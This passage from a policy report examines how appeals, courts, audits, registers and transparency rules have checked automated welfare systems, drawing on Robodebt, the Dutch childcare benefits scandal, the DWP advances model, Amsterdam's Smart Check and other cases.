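About 116,000 people have registered for the new compensation. They can choose a fixed payment or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. The fixed payment is A$1,750, or A$1,000 for people who repaid nothing or owed at least as much as they repaid. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to end in March 2027 and the individually assessed ones to start in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*, updated October 2026). Somebody who received a false debt in 2016 may therefore wait 12 years for full compensation.

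### Automated cancellations and Australian reform

While the Royal Commission was examining Robodebt, another Australian system was unlawfully cancelling people's benefits. Since 2018, software has helped enforce the requirements that unemployed people must meet to keep their benefits, such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Cancelling a person's payment after a breach was mandatory until April 2022, when parliament changed the law to let officials choose whether to do so. The software kept cancelling payments as if it were still mandatory.

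The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the cancellation of job seekers' income support payments in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework*. About 1,000 people lost their payments, though Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers' benefits* gives both 1,009 and 964. The employment department waited ten months after recognising the problem to pause the cancellations.

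Carney notes that appeals did not expose this fault. A person who had missed an appointment might well have accepted that she had broken the rule, without knowing that an official was now supposed to consider whether cancellation was fair. The department has since promised to involve a public servant in every decision to penalise someone. *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the employment department's page on the repairs, describes legal and technical reviews of the system. The department planned to restart some of the paused penalties from 26 October 2026.

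Australia has made it harder for an agency to hide rulings against it. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced an earlier tribunal in October 2024, can publish important benefit rulings with the names removed. It can also send a difficult case to a panel of senior members, whose decisions other members must consider. Its president must tell ministers and agencies about faults that affect many people, and an agency has three months to report what it has done about them.

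An early case suggests that these changes can work. Services Australia, which now runs benefit payments, had been assigning earnings to the wrong fortnights when a person's pay period overlapped two benefit periods, causing at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. In 2024 a senior panel of the old tribunal ruled that the method was wrong, and the government soon paused recovery of the affected debts. The new tribunal then issued its first formal report of a systemic fault, about this error. The council that received the report decided not to hold an inquiry, and parliament later dealt with the errors through a retrospective law and a compensation scheme.

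The new tribunal still publishes few of its social security decisions. It had finished 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and had published 104 decisions by the end of July, or about 2 percent if the two figures cover roughly the same cases.

Reform of the software itself has moved more slowly. In its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government counted 56 recommendations and accepted them all, at least in principle, but the Royal Commission listed 57. Carney reports that the government rejected the proposal to end automatic secrecy for cabinet documents, so the workings of a future scheme could stay hidden in the same way. From December 2026, privacy law will require the bodies it covers to disclose that they use personal data in significant automated decisions, but not how the software works. In July 2026, three years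 after the Royal Commission recommended a framework for automated decisions, the government promised one for federal agencies, but it has given few details.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Australian tribunal often identified what was wrong, but the government ignored its findings. In the Netherlands, the highest court for benefit cases sided with the agency for years, so parents who appealed mostly lost.

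Working parents in the Netherlands can get childcare benefit in advance from a branch of the tax authority, and they pay part of the cost themselves. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the benefits office demanded the whole year's benefit back. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the benefit was €10,000, and a mother could prove only €1,500 of her own €2,000 share. The office would have demanded all €10,000, whereas reducing the benefit in proportion to the costs she had proved would have meant repaying about €417.

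Political pressure to find fraud grew in 2013, after journalists revealed that a gang had organised false benefit claims by people from Bulgaria. The Dutch tax authority set up a team to investigate childcare agencies and other intermediaries suspected of helping with fraud. In 2014 it stopped payments to more than 200 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong. A parliamentary committee reported in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that officials had assumed that 80 percent of the parents who used a suspected agency were fraudsters. Parents whom the tax authority accused of intent or gross negligence could not get an affordable repayment plan, and many fell deep into debt.

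#### What the risk model did

In 2013, the benefits office also began using a model that scored applications for their risk of being wrong. Officials checked those with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials were not told why an application had scored highly. The model considered whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

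The model helped determine whose papers an official examined, and it led to more checks on people without Dutch nationality. But families lost a whole year's benefit over a missing receipt because the office read the law strictly. The fraud team, rather than the model, selected the families in Eindhoven because of the agency they used.

The harsh repayment rule did most of the financial damage, so accounts that blame the whole scandal on an algorithm are incomplete. Switching off the model would have ended one source of discrimination without changing that rule. Under a proportionate rule, the mother in the example would have owed hundreds of euros instead of thousands, though the discrimination would have continued.

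#### Why the courts did not stop it

The Council of State, which has the final say on benefit disputes, held that the law did not allow officials to reclaim only part of the benefit. Lower courts generally followed this reading even when they saw that the result was harsh. A parent who proved that she had made an honest mistake could still lose, because under this reading her honesty did not affect the amount reclaimed.

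Parents and judges also lacked information. The parliamentary committee criticised the benefits office for withholding relevant documents from them. Each judge saw one family with incomplete receipts, but not the suspicion that had led officials to investigate hundreds of families together. Carney cites research by Maarten Bouwmeester, who also blames complicated rules, political support for strict welfare conditions and a shortage of legal aid.

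As in Australia, an official inside the agency had seen the problem. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, advised that the office had treated the families in the Eindhoven case wrongly and should compensate them. The national ombudsman also called for compensation that year. The office did not follow this advice.

In October 2019 the Council of State reinterpreted the existing law, without any new legislation from Parliament, to let officials reclaim a proportionate amount. The court later reviewed its own conduct and accepted that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long. The government resigned in January 2021. It promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent, and tens of thousands of people have since qualified.

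Appeals can correct a decision only if judges consider it contrary to the law. Better record-keeping would not remove this limit, as the Dutch case shows. While the Council of State held to the strict reading of the law, a low rate of successful appeals would have made the benefits office look accurate.

### Two successful challenges

Courts have sometimes corrected a whole system, usually when the case concerned something that affected everyone the same way. One example is Idaho's formula for disabled people's home care, which the state's health agency tried to keep secret. In 2011 many people's care budgets fell sharply, and the letters they received did not explain why.

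The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued on behalf of what became a class of about 4,000 people. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that blocked the benefit cuts, because a person can't effectively challenge a cut if the notice doesn't give the reason for it. Since the agency had sent similar notices to everyone, the fault did not depend on any one person's medical needs.

The lawsuit also gave the claimants' experts access to the formula. Richard Eppink, the lawyer who led the case, said the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records because of errors and missing data, then built the formula from the rest. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated the constitutional right to fair procedure. The state agreed in a settlement to develop a new method. The remedy covered people who had never appealed, but it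 came about five years after the cuts.

The Spanish transparency organisation Civio won access to the source code of a benefits system, although it was not claiming any benefit itself. The system, BOSCO, is a rule-based government program that electricity companies use to check who qualifies for a discount on their bills. Civio found that BOSCO was refusing some people who qualified, and in 2018 it asked for the code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two courts agreed with the government before Civio won.

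The Supreme Court ruled for Civio in September 2025. It held that public access to information matters more when software affects people's rights, and that neither objection justified keeping this code secret. Outsiders who have the code can look for mistakes that affect every applicant, without waiting for one of them to appeal.

The Spanish ruling made the code available for inspection but did not itself grant anyone a discount. A similar ruling would achieve less for a predictive model, because nobody can check such a model from its source code alone.

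### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, also gives claimants a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check.

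The court ruled that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way the person can understand. A complicated formula does not meet this requirement, but telling the person how different personal data would have changed the result might. For example, a benefits office could tell a claimant that it would have approved her claim if its records had shown two children instead of one. She could then see that a child was missing from her file. If the organisation claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

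This right depends largely on whether a person took part in the decision. An agency may argue that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply because an official approved the result. The Court of Justice limited that argument in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. How much an official must do before a benefit decision stops counting as automated is still disputed.

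The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a right to an explanation even when a decision is not fully automated. A person whom a decision seriously harms can ask what role a high-risk AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits can count as high-risk. But the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so the calculation behind Robodebt would probably fall outside it.

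An explanation also has to reach the claimant while she can still use it. Carney argues that agencies should notify people as soon as the information could help them decide whether to challenge a decision, and again when telling them of their right to appeal. *The Automated Welfare State* contrasts Robodebt with a Swedish student benefit programme in which officials explained how they reached a figure and gave students an immediate chance to correct wrong information.

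Even a perfect explanation of a decision covers only one person's case. A parent might learn that her nationality had raised her risk score, but someone would have to compare cases to find out how many other parents had been affected in the same way.

Whether people should be able to appeal when a model flags their claim for investigation is disputed. Carney thinks they should not, because the model does the same job as an investigator choosing which files to open and causes no additional harm. He would have regulators check such models for bias instead. His argument is weaker where the investigation itself burdens claimants, as it does in Britain's Targeted Case Review.

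### Appeals, group cases and checks before launch

Carney thinks the Australian reforms have restored adequate ways for individuals to challenge decisions. But he doubts that those challenges can control a large automated programme, because few people bring them and software makes mistakes quickly. At its pace of 20,000 debts a week, Robodebt would produce about 520,000 more during a six-month appeal.

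An individual appeal is still the easiest way to discover facts that the agency does not have. No test before launch could have revealed that a particular person's employer had sent the wrong figures to the tax office. Group cases are better suited to a fault that affects many people. They can force an agency to hand over documents, and the agency cannot end the case by cancelling one person's debt. They can also include people who would never have sued alone.

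But group cases are slow and expensive, and they usually begin after the harm is done. Some depend on public money that the government controls. Carney warns that nothing in Australian law stops a future government from barring legal aid bodies from bringing cases in the public interest. Claimants in the Arkansas and Michigan cases waited years for a remedy, as did many in Gules-Guctas's 71 dockets.

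The department could have prevented Robodebt by sending a trial batch of 1,000 letters before launch and comparing its income averages with people's payslips. Since most claimants' earnings varied from fortnight to fortnight, the fault would have been obvious. Carney suggests that governments should introduce such programmes as trials and change them in response to what users report.

Carney is sceptical of more ambitious consultation. Australian departments have to find savings for each budget, and ministers will not reveal a measure worth billions before its official announcement. After that, they have a strong reason to treat consultation as a formality. Carney says a public hearing before an independent body would probably give enough protection, but that cost, delay and politics have kept it from being a serious option. He would give a regulator the power to find and stop harmful systems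 without waiting for complaints.

The case histories support his scepticism about relying on appeals, but they also show what checks before launch can miss. Australia's government had legal advice against averaging before Robodebt began, so a further review would have helped only if officials had to include its result in the cabinet proposal. The cancellations of jobseekers' payments became unlawful when the law changed, four years after the software's launch. Lawyers reviewing the Dutch repayment rule during most of the childcare scandal would have found that the highest court supported it.

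These methods therefore have to be used together. Checks before launch are best for faults that a test case can reveal, appeals for wrong facts and unanticipated changes, and group cases for faults that an agency knows about but refuses to fix. None of them works well if the agency can withhold the results.

### What agencies would have to publish

No agency in these cases published enough information to show what share of its errors were corrected on appeal. Carney calculated that one in 2,000 Robodebt decisions reached the tribunal, but he could do this only because a lawsuit and a public inquiry had established how many debts were wrong. He believes it was the first such calculation in the world.

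To make the calculation routine, an agency would give each automated system a label and attach it to every decision, complaint and appeal. Every three months it would publish, for each system:

- how many decisions it made and how many people it notified
- how many people sought a review, gave up or reached the tribunal
- how many decisions it reversed, including those it changed just before a hearing
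- the cause of each reversal, such as a wrong record, a coding mistake or a misreading of the law
- how long it took from the first reversal with a given cause to the repair, and how many decisions it made in between
- how many other people it found with the same problem, and how much it repaid them

It would also have to check a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, because it cannot tell from appeals how many errors remain. Suppose the agency in the opening example made 200,000 decisions, and all 500 appeals came from people with wrong decisions. A sample of 1,000 unappealed decisions would contain about 48 errors, so the agency could estimate that roughly 9,500 errors remained besides the 500 that people had appealed.

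Appeals alone corrected 300 of those 10,000 wrong decisions, or 3 percent. If the agency traced the faulty formula and repaid another 7,700 people, the share corrected would rise to 80 percent. An outside panel should recheck some of the sample, since an agency that misreads the law would otherwise repeat its mistake in the audit. The panel could not overrule a country's highest court, but it could report how many families were losing thousands of euros over a missing receipt because of a strict reading of the law.

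Researchers could test the supporters' claim that software is easier to correct if they had the same figures for programmes that officials run by hand. The claim would hold if agencies corrected a larger share of the errors in automated programmes, and did so before many more occurred. If most reversals still corrected only one claimant's case, automation would have enabled agencies to find everyone else affected by the same error but not required them to do so.

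## Whether auditors, parliaments and public registers can check these systems

Auditors, parliamentary committees and journalists can examine a system before anyone complains, whereas an appeal begins after someone has lost money. They can also look at thousands of decisions together, but how much they discover depends on what the agency shows them.

### Five levels of access

Some outsiders know only that a system exists, while a few can order an agency to switch it off.

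| What the outside body has | What it can find out or do | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the system exists | Which agency uses it, for what, and who built it | Whether it works |
| Documents | Whether the agency assessed and tested it | Whether it behaves as the documents describe |
| Data on outcomes | How often its flags are right, and for whom | Which factor causes a disparity |
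| Access for testing | How a score changes when one fact changes | How staff use the score in live cases |
| Power to stop it | Make the agency act on a finding | Any fault it lacks the information to see |

Suppose a model flags people who have moved house often. A member of parliament could learn from a register that the agency uses a model to choose which claims to check. The agency's documents might show that the developers never considered homeless claimants. Outcome data might show that 95 percent of the flags on people without a fixed address were false. An auditor who could run the model could then lower the number of moves in a claimant's record, see the score fall, and confirm the cause. A regulator with the right powers could suspend the model until the agency fixed it.

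Outside bodies do not always gain access in this order. For example, a regulator may have the power to ban a system that nobody has told it about.

### Finding out that a system exists

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in the register, and readers can't tell whether the others use no AI or didn't report it.

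Most entries describe what the software does and how much time it should save. They rarely explain how staff learn to use it, how much discretion they keep, or how often the output is wrong. About a quarter do not specify what data the system uses. The border agency's tool for flagging high-risk travellers and goods draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system listed, but its entry barely describes how officers review the flags.

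One entry directly concerns benefits. It describes a model that looks for employment insurance cases where recalculation would change nothing. If staff skip those cases, a wrong prediction could leave a claimant underpaid. An auditor would want to know how many of those cases someone had recalculated anyway to check the predictions.

The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool for processing visa and permit applications. Canada's immigration department has said that Chinook contains no AI, which may explain the omission. But a register that covers only AI could also have left out Robodebt and MiDAS, which applied simple rules and arithmetic.

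Das and colleagues studied the register rather than the systems it lists, so an entry that does not mention training does not prove that staff are untrained. They also did not calculate how often their coders agreed when interpreting the entries. Even a perfect federal register would miss much of the software that matters to claimants, because Canada's provinces run welfare.

In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 107 uses of AI on its internal list in 2024, while the public list that December had 49, according to GAO. The rules let agencies withhold sensitive uses, some research projects and common commercial products. The gap has since widened. The IRS had 225 uses by December 2025, while the Treasury's next public list had 61, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*.

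The internal list also had gaps. GAO found that it omitted several tools that criminal investigators use to gather information online. A project that looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS systems began in November 2022 but did not appear on the list until June 2025. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the project would benefit the agency. One entry covered two tools that worked independently, so the total depended on what officials counted as a single use.

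Such gaps also cost the agency money. Two IRS units had separate AI projects to find possible audit issues on the same tax form. Officials in one unit said they might have saved time and resources if they had known about the other project sooner.

The Small Business Administration, which lends to American businesses and screened applications for pandemic relief, did not publish a list of its AI uses until March 2026, although the requirement dates from 2020. Its officials told GAO that they could not determine why, because records were missing and staff had changed. *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (Collins, 2026) adds that from 2021 to 2023 officials believed they had nothing to report, and that in 2024 they kept an internal list but did not publish it. By then, the agency had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud.

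AI might help auditors find systems that agencies have failed to list. GAO reported in March 2026 that the IRS already had contract software that could use AI to search the full text of its contracts for signs of AI. An official who had piloted simpler keyword searches thought the approach feasible, but as of May 2025 the procurement office had no plans to review existing contracts. GAO did not test how many unlisted systems such a search would find. An auditor could test the software by mixing 50 contracts known to involve AI with 1,000 others and counting how many of the 50 it found.

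The Dutch public register has been similarly incomplete. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the central government, asked 70 public bodies about their AI and learned of 433 systems. Only about 5 percent of these systems were in the register.

### What an auditor learns from documents

Once auditors know about a system, they can ask whether the agency assessed its risks before using it. In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, an independent watchdog, reported on five high-impact AI systems that help the IRS select its work. According to ExecutiveGov, two of the five had no documented impact assessment, and the assessments for the other three predated the current federal rules.

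The agency had records of how it tested the data for only one of the five systems. Managers and data scientists told the inspectors that they had checked the data for all five and found it suitable. That may be true, but without records nobody else can confirm it or repeat the checks. The inspectors also noticed that the systems get their data from a warehouse whose internal web page advises staff not to use warehouse data in place of the original sources for operational decisions.

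IRS managers agreed that standard records would help them make consistent decisions about risk, but they had not made these records a priority, as FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports. The agency has since adopted standard checks and promised to finish its impact assessments by November 2026.

Five systems out of 225 are too few to show how common these gaps are across the agency, and missing records do not show that the systems choose the wrong cases. An auditor who relies on paperwork can also approve a harmful system because its file is complete.

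The Netherlands Court of Audit published an audit framework for algorithms in 2021 and applied it in 2022 to nine algorithms, including one that helped assess applications for rent benefit. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six had weaknesses such as poor control over the algorithm's performance, possible bias or inadequate protection against unauthorised access. The court's 2024 survey covered far more systems in less depth and relied on what public bodies reported about themselves. It found that they had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. Every audit office faces this choice between examining a few systems closely and asking a little about many.

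### Britain's model for benefit advances

The British model for Universal Credit advances shows what outsiders can learn when an agency releases data on outcomes, and how long that can take. New claimants wait weeks for their first payment, but can ask for an advance and repay it later. They once had to attend a meeting to get one. After the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) let people apply online, fraudsters made an estimated 100,000 false claims in 18 months, worth about £100–150 million.

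DWP responded with several new controls, including a predictive model that it trained on past claims. The National Audit Office dates the model's use from May 2022. It works as follows:

1. The model gives each new request a score for the likelihood of fraud or error.
2. DWP pauses payment if the score is above a threshold, and sends the request to a caseworker.
3. DWP adds a control group of randomly selected requests and removes the scores. The caseworker does not know whether the model flagged a request.
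4. The caseworker examines the evidence, sometimes asking the claimant for more, and approves or rejects the advance.
5. DWP feeds the results back into the model.

Hiding the scores guards against automation bias, and the control group lets DWP measure how well the model works. DWP found the model about three times as effective as random selection at identifying the risk of fraud.

#### What the savings figures leave out

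The estimated saving of £4.4 million over three years is gross, and nobody can calculate the net saving because DWP cannot separate the model's cost from its wider spending on data analytics. Schofield (2025) told MPs in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the savings were less than £5 million and that caseworkers had rejected about 7,000 requests the model identified as high-risk. A saving of £4.4 million works out at roughly £630 per rejected request.

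DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25 (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*), so the rejections amount to fewer than two for every 1,000 advances. Schofield attributes most of the fall in fraud to the other controls. DWP does not routinely investigate a random sample of advances to measure fraud. It infers that fraud cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024-25, a range too wide to show whether the model stops most of the fraud or hardly any.

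The number of false positives also can't be calculated from the threefold advantage alone. Suppose caseworkers reject 3 percent of the control cases and 9 percent of the flagged ones. The model would have to flag about 78,000 requests to produce 7,000 rejections, and about 71,000 of those requests would be legitimate. At £15 per review, as in the earlier invented accounts, staff time would cost £1.2 million. But if caseworkers reject 25 percent of the control cases and 75 percent of the flagged ones, the model would have flagged only about 9,300 requests, including 2,300 legitimate ones. The rejection rate among control cases would be enough to calculate the number of false positives, and knowing it would hardly help anyone deceive the model.

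#### The dispute over fairness

DWP analysed the model's fairness in early 2024 but did not publish the results, arguing that publication would make the model less effective against fraud. It said in its annual report that the analysis raised no immediate concerns about discrimination. DWP released a partly redacted version of the analysis late that year after a freedom of information request from the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The Guardian reported that the analysis showed statistically significant differences between groups.

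In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, recommended that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) share its findings. DWP privately briefed the committee's members in June and published a new analysis covering 2024-25 in July.

The published test compares how often the model flags people in each group with how often caseworkers reject the flagged requests. The model flagged older applicants more often, and those flags were less often correct. The National Audit Office reports this finding for people aged 45 and over, while Trendall reports it for people aged 35 and over.

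The result for foreign nationals is harder to interpret because the model flagged them more often than British applicants, but caseworkers rejected flagged requests from both groups at the same rate. For example, if each group made 1,000 requests, the model might flag 50 from British applicants and 100 from foreign ones. If caseworkers rejected 30 percent of the flagged requests in each group, 35 honest British applicants and 70 honest foreign ones would have faced a check.

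In this example, a flag is equally reliable for both groups, but an honest foreign applicant is about twice as likely to receive one as an honest British applicant. This could be because fraud is more common among the foreign applicants, or because the model misses more of the British fraud. If there are enough random control cases, they could help distinguish between these explanations, because the model did not choose them.

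Both the main test and the control cases depend on caseworkers' decisions. If caseworkers wrongly reject one group more often, the test will make it look justified for the model to flag that group more often.

DWP could test for discrimination by age, but not by the other eight characteristics that British equality law protects. It tests a characteristic only if it has data on at least 70 percent of the people concerned, and too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions on characteristics such as race and disability. The threshold helps avoid misleading results from an unrepresentative group of respondents, but it leaves possible discrimination unexamined. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's warning that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". A separate survey of a random sample of applicants, with careful follow-up of people who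 did not reply, could provide some of the missing data.

DWP decided to keep the model. It found that a flag delayed payment by a median of one day, about the same as its other fraud checks, and promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities. A one-day delay may matter a lot to someone who requested an advance because she has no money for food.

### Secrecy and scrutiny

DWP has a legitimate reason to keep some details secret. Organised criminals can submit many false claims and learn from the ones that succeed. If they knew the model ignored requests below a certain amount, they would ask for just under that amount. Officials told the National Audit Office that they sometimes struggle to meet transparency requirements without helping fraudsters avoid their controls.

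The risk of helping fraudsters depends on what an agency discloses. The exact threshold and the weight of each factor could help a fraudster design a claim. The cost of the software, the number of honest people it flags and the name of its supplier would be much less useful. Figures for different age groups carry an intermediate risk, because a criminal with stolen identities might choose younger ones if he knew the model flagged older applicants more often.

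DWP's record casts doubt on its broader claim. It had argued that publishing its fairness analysis would weaken the model, then published one and kept using the model. DWP could measure any harm from publication by comparing the model's advantage over random selection before and after July 2025. If the model remained about three times as effective as random selection, the harm would have been small.

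Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common form on which public bodies describe their algorithms, does not solve this problem either. DWP eventually published a record for the advances model, but Trendall found that it had withheld information from 17 fields. These covered how much data the system uses, how DWP collects and stores it, and which outside bodies receive it. DWP relied on an exemption that protects the prevention and detection of crime.

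Someone who makes a freedom of information request can complain to a regulator if an agency misuses this exemption, but nobody has an equivalent right to challenge a gap in a transparency record. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that departments therefore risk "marking their own homework". An independent reviewer could read the withheld fields in confidence and decide which of them would actually help a criminal. The same problem will arise if DWP adopts the partly secret model it is trialling for Targeted Case Review.

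Confidential access for auditors and MPs is a partial answer. The National Audit Office could examine DWP's documents and publish an account of the process without revealing the threshold. A private briefing for MPs is a weaker check because they cannot ask outside statisticians to verify what they hear.

### Amsterdam's abandoned model

Published figures can show that a model treats groups differently, but somebody has to run the model to find out why and to see whether a fix works. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, a predictive model that it hoped would help choose which welfare applications to investigate further. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025, with access to the model and the people who built it.

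Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. Its first version still wrongly flagged foreign nationals more often than Dutch ones. The facts it used could correlate with the ones it left out, and the model had learned any bias in the past investigations it was trained on.

The developers changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, which largely removed the disparity in their tests. The city tried Smart Check on new applications for three months in 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

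One plausible reason for the reversal is that the correction was fitted to the people in the old records, and the new applicants differed from them. The city had assessed the risks, consulted benefit recipients and tested for bias, so a document-based audit before the pilot might well have approved Smart Check despite the remaining fault, which appeared only when the system was used on live applications.

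Amsterdam could easily stop using Smart Check because its caseworkers were still choosing applications themselves, and the city had not yet cut their jobs or come to depend on the software. DWP had more reason to keep its advances model, which clearly beat random selection, whereas Smart Check offered no improvement to offset its unfairness. But Amsterdam set a harder test by comparing Smart Check with experienced staff rather than random selection.

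Outsiders have occasionally been able to run a model themselves. Rotterdam suspended its welfare-fraud model in 2021, after criticism from the city's own audit office, and later gave it to journalists from Lighthouse Reports and Wired. The journalists changed one characteristic at a time and found that being a woman or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. Because the city had already stopped using the model, the tests could only explain past harm.

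### The rules, and who can enforce them

American, British and European rules give outsiders different levels of access:

| Rules | What agencies must do | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Assess high-impact AI, document its purpose, data and effects, and stop using it if it does not meet the requirements | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
| UK transparency standard | Publish a record of each algorithmic tool the standard covers | Mandatory government policy since 2024, but not law |
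| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Assess risks, keep logs and technical records, arrange human oversight, and register the system | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |

The American memorandum, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet its standards. But the IRS is already using systems that lack the required assessments, which it expects to complete seven months after the deadline. In July 2026, managers in its research unit said they still had no guidance from the Treasury on how to apply the memorandum. The memorandum also applies only to federal agencies, while states decide most claims for SNAP, Medicaid and unemployment benefits.

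Neither GAO nor the inspector general can make an agency stop using a system. They rely on the agency to accept their recommendations and on Congress to press it if it doesn't. A House bill would require the Small Business Administration to carry out GAO's recommendations and send two committees a plan within 45 days of the bill becoming law. This would make GAO's advice legally binding, but only for one agency and mostly on disclosure.

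Many more records have appeared under the British standard since ministers made it mandatory. Trendall counted 125 in April 2026, all but nine of them published since the start of 2025. A record shows the public that a system exists and describes some of its features, but it doesn't give anyone the right to test the system.

The EU's rules go further. Public bodies that use high-risk AI systems will have to assess their effects on fundamental rights and enter them in an EU database. National regulators will be able to demand documents and training data and order a system's withdrawal. Bodies that protect fundamental rights will be able to ask for tests if the documents are not enough to establish whether the law has been broken. Because of the postponement, claimants will wait 16 months longer for protections that were due in August 2026. Like the Act's right to an explanation, these duties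 will probably not cover simple rule-based systems.

The Dutch government created an algorithm watchdog within the data protection authority after the childcare benefits scandal. In *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe (2025) found that the watchdog, which coordinates supervision, had no formal powers of its own at the time of their study and had to persuade others or rely on other regulators' powers. Segeren has worked at the authority, so the study is partly an insider's account.

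The watchdog's wide view is still useful because Dutch benefit agencies and local authorities exchange data automatically through a shared network, and a wrong record in one body can lead to a wrong decision in another. If an auditor examined only the second body, its software might appear to work correctly. Segeren and colleagues therefore map the whole chain of organisations, including policymakers and supervisors, to find where somebody could have prevented the harm.

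### How to tell whether an audit changed a system

Most of the changes that followed these audits were to what agencies recorded or published. The IRS began listing two AI uses by ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities, after GAO recommended it. DWP published its fairness analysis after pressure from MPs and campaigners. These steps make later checks easier, but they don't help honest claimants if the model keeps flagging them.

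DWP's promised retraining of its model is an opportunity to check whether decisions change. The old and new versions could score the same requests for a month. Caseworkers would review every request flagged by either version, along with the random control cases, without knowing why each case was selected. Because the applicants would be the same, a change in who was applying could not explain any difference between the versions.

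The National Audit Office could then check whether the new version flagged fewer honest older applicants, whether it still found about three times as much fraud as random selection, and whether a new disparity had appeared for another group, as one did in Amsterdam. It should repeat the comparison six months later because DWP keeps feeding new results into the model.

An improvement after an audit may not be due to the audit, since the agency may have already planned the repair. To measure an audit's effect, an audit office with many systems to examine could choose by lottery which to audit this year and which to leave until next year, then compare the two groups. Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities for anti-corruption audits by lottery, which allowed economists to show that an audit reduced later corruption.

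For benefit systems, the audit office would count how many agencies in the audited and unaudited groups changed a rule, threshold or model, or stopped using the system, within a year. If 10 percent of unaudited systems and 30 percent of audited ones changed, about 62 systems in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The office would also need to measure errors in both groups before and after the audits, because an agency can change its software without making it more accurate.

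## Whether automation lowers public trust, and what that does to oversight

An audit can uncover a fault that no claimant has noticed, but appeals, complaints and corrected records require people to come forward. Whether they do depends partly on how much they trust the agency and the bodies that check it.

### Trust, and whether an agency deserves it

A person can trust a particular decision, the agency that made it, or government in general. Suppose a benefits office refuses a woman's claim and she thinks it got her income wrong. She may well appeal if she still trusts the tribunal, even if she no longer trusts the office, but she may give up if she thinks the whole state is against her. Distrust of a decision is therefore most useful to overseers when people still trust somebody to correct it.

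An agency deserves trust if most of its decisions are right and it corrects the wrong ones. Surveys of public trust don't measure whether an agency meets this standard. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a review of 83 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that definitions of trust were often incomplete or missing. Some studies left out vulnerability, meaning that the person who trusts has something to lose. Someone who claims no benefits, for example, risks little by saying in a survey that she trusts welfare software.

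More trust can also make oversight worse. Imagine an agency that makes 100,000 decisions, of which 10,000 are wrong:

| What claimants believe | Appeals against wrong decisions | Appeals against correct decisions | Share of appeals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every decision is right | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| No decision can be trusted | 2,000 | 18,000 | 10% |
| Some decisions are wrong, and they can often tell which | 2,000 | 900 | 69% |

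In the first row, the agency learns of only 1 percent of its mistakes. In the second, it learns of 20 percent, but the valid appeals are mixed in with 18,000 mistaken ones. The third row is best for oversight, and it is possible only if claimants receive reasons they can check against their own records.

### Software compared with officials

In the most relevant recent experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) asked 1,198 people in Britain to imagine how their country handled tax returns, welfare claims and bail. For each task, participants read one of five descriptions, chosen at random. In one, officials did the work. In another, an AI system did it with good results. The other three described the same good results but each added a problem: the government could no longer manage without the AI, people could not effectively challenge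 it, or nobody could see how it reached its decisions.

The favourable description of AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, a little over a third of the usual spread in people's answers. It also increased people's feeling of having lost control over government decisions by 0.36 points, from 4.14 on a scale from 1 to 7. Adding any one of the problems to the description raised that feeling to about 5.4 and brought trust below its level when officials did the work. Between 66 and 71 percent of the people who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

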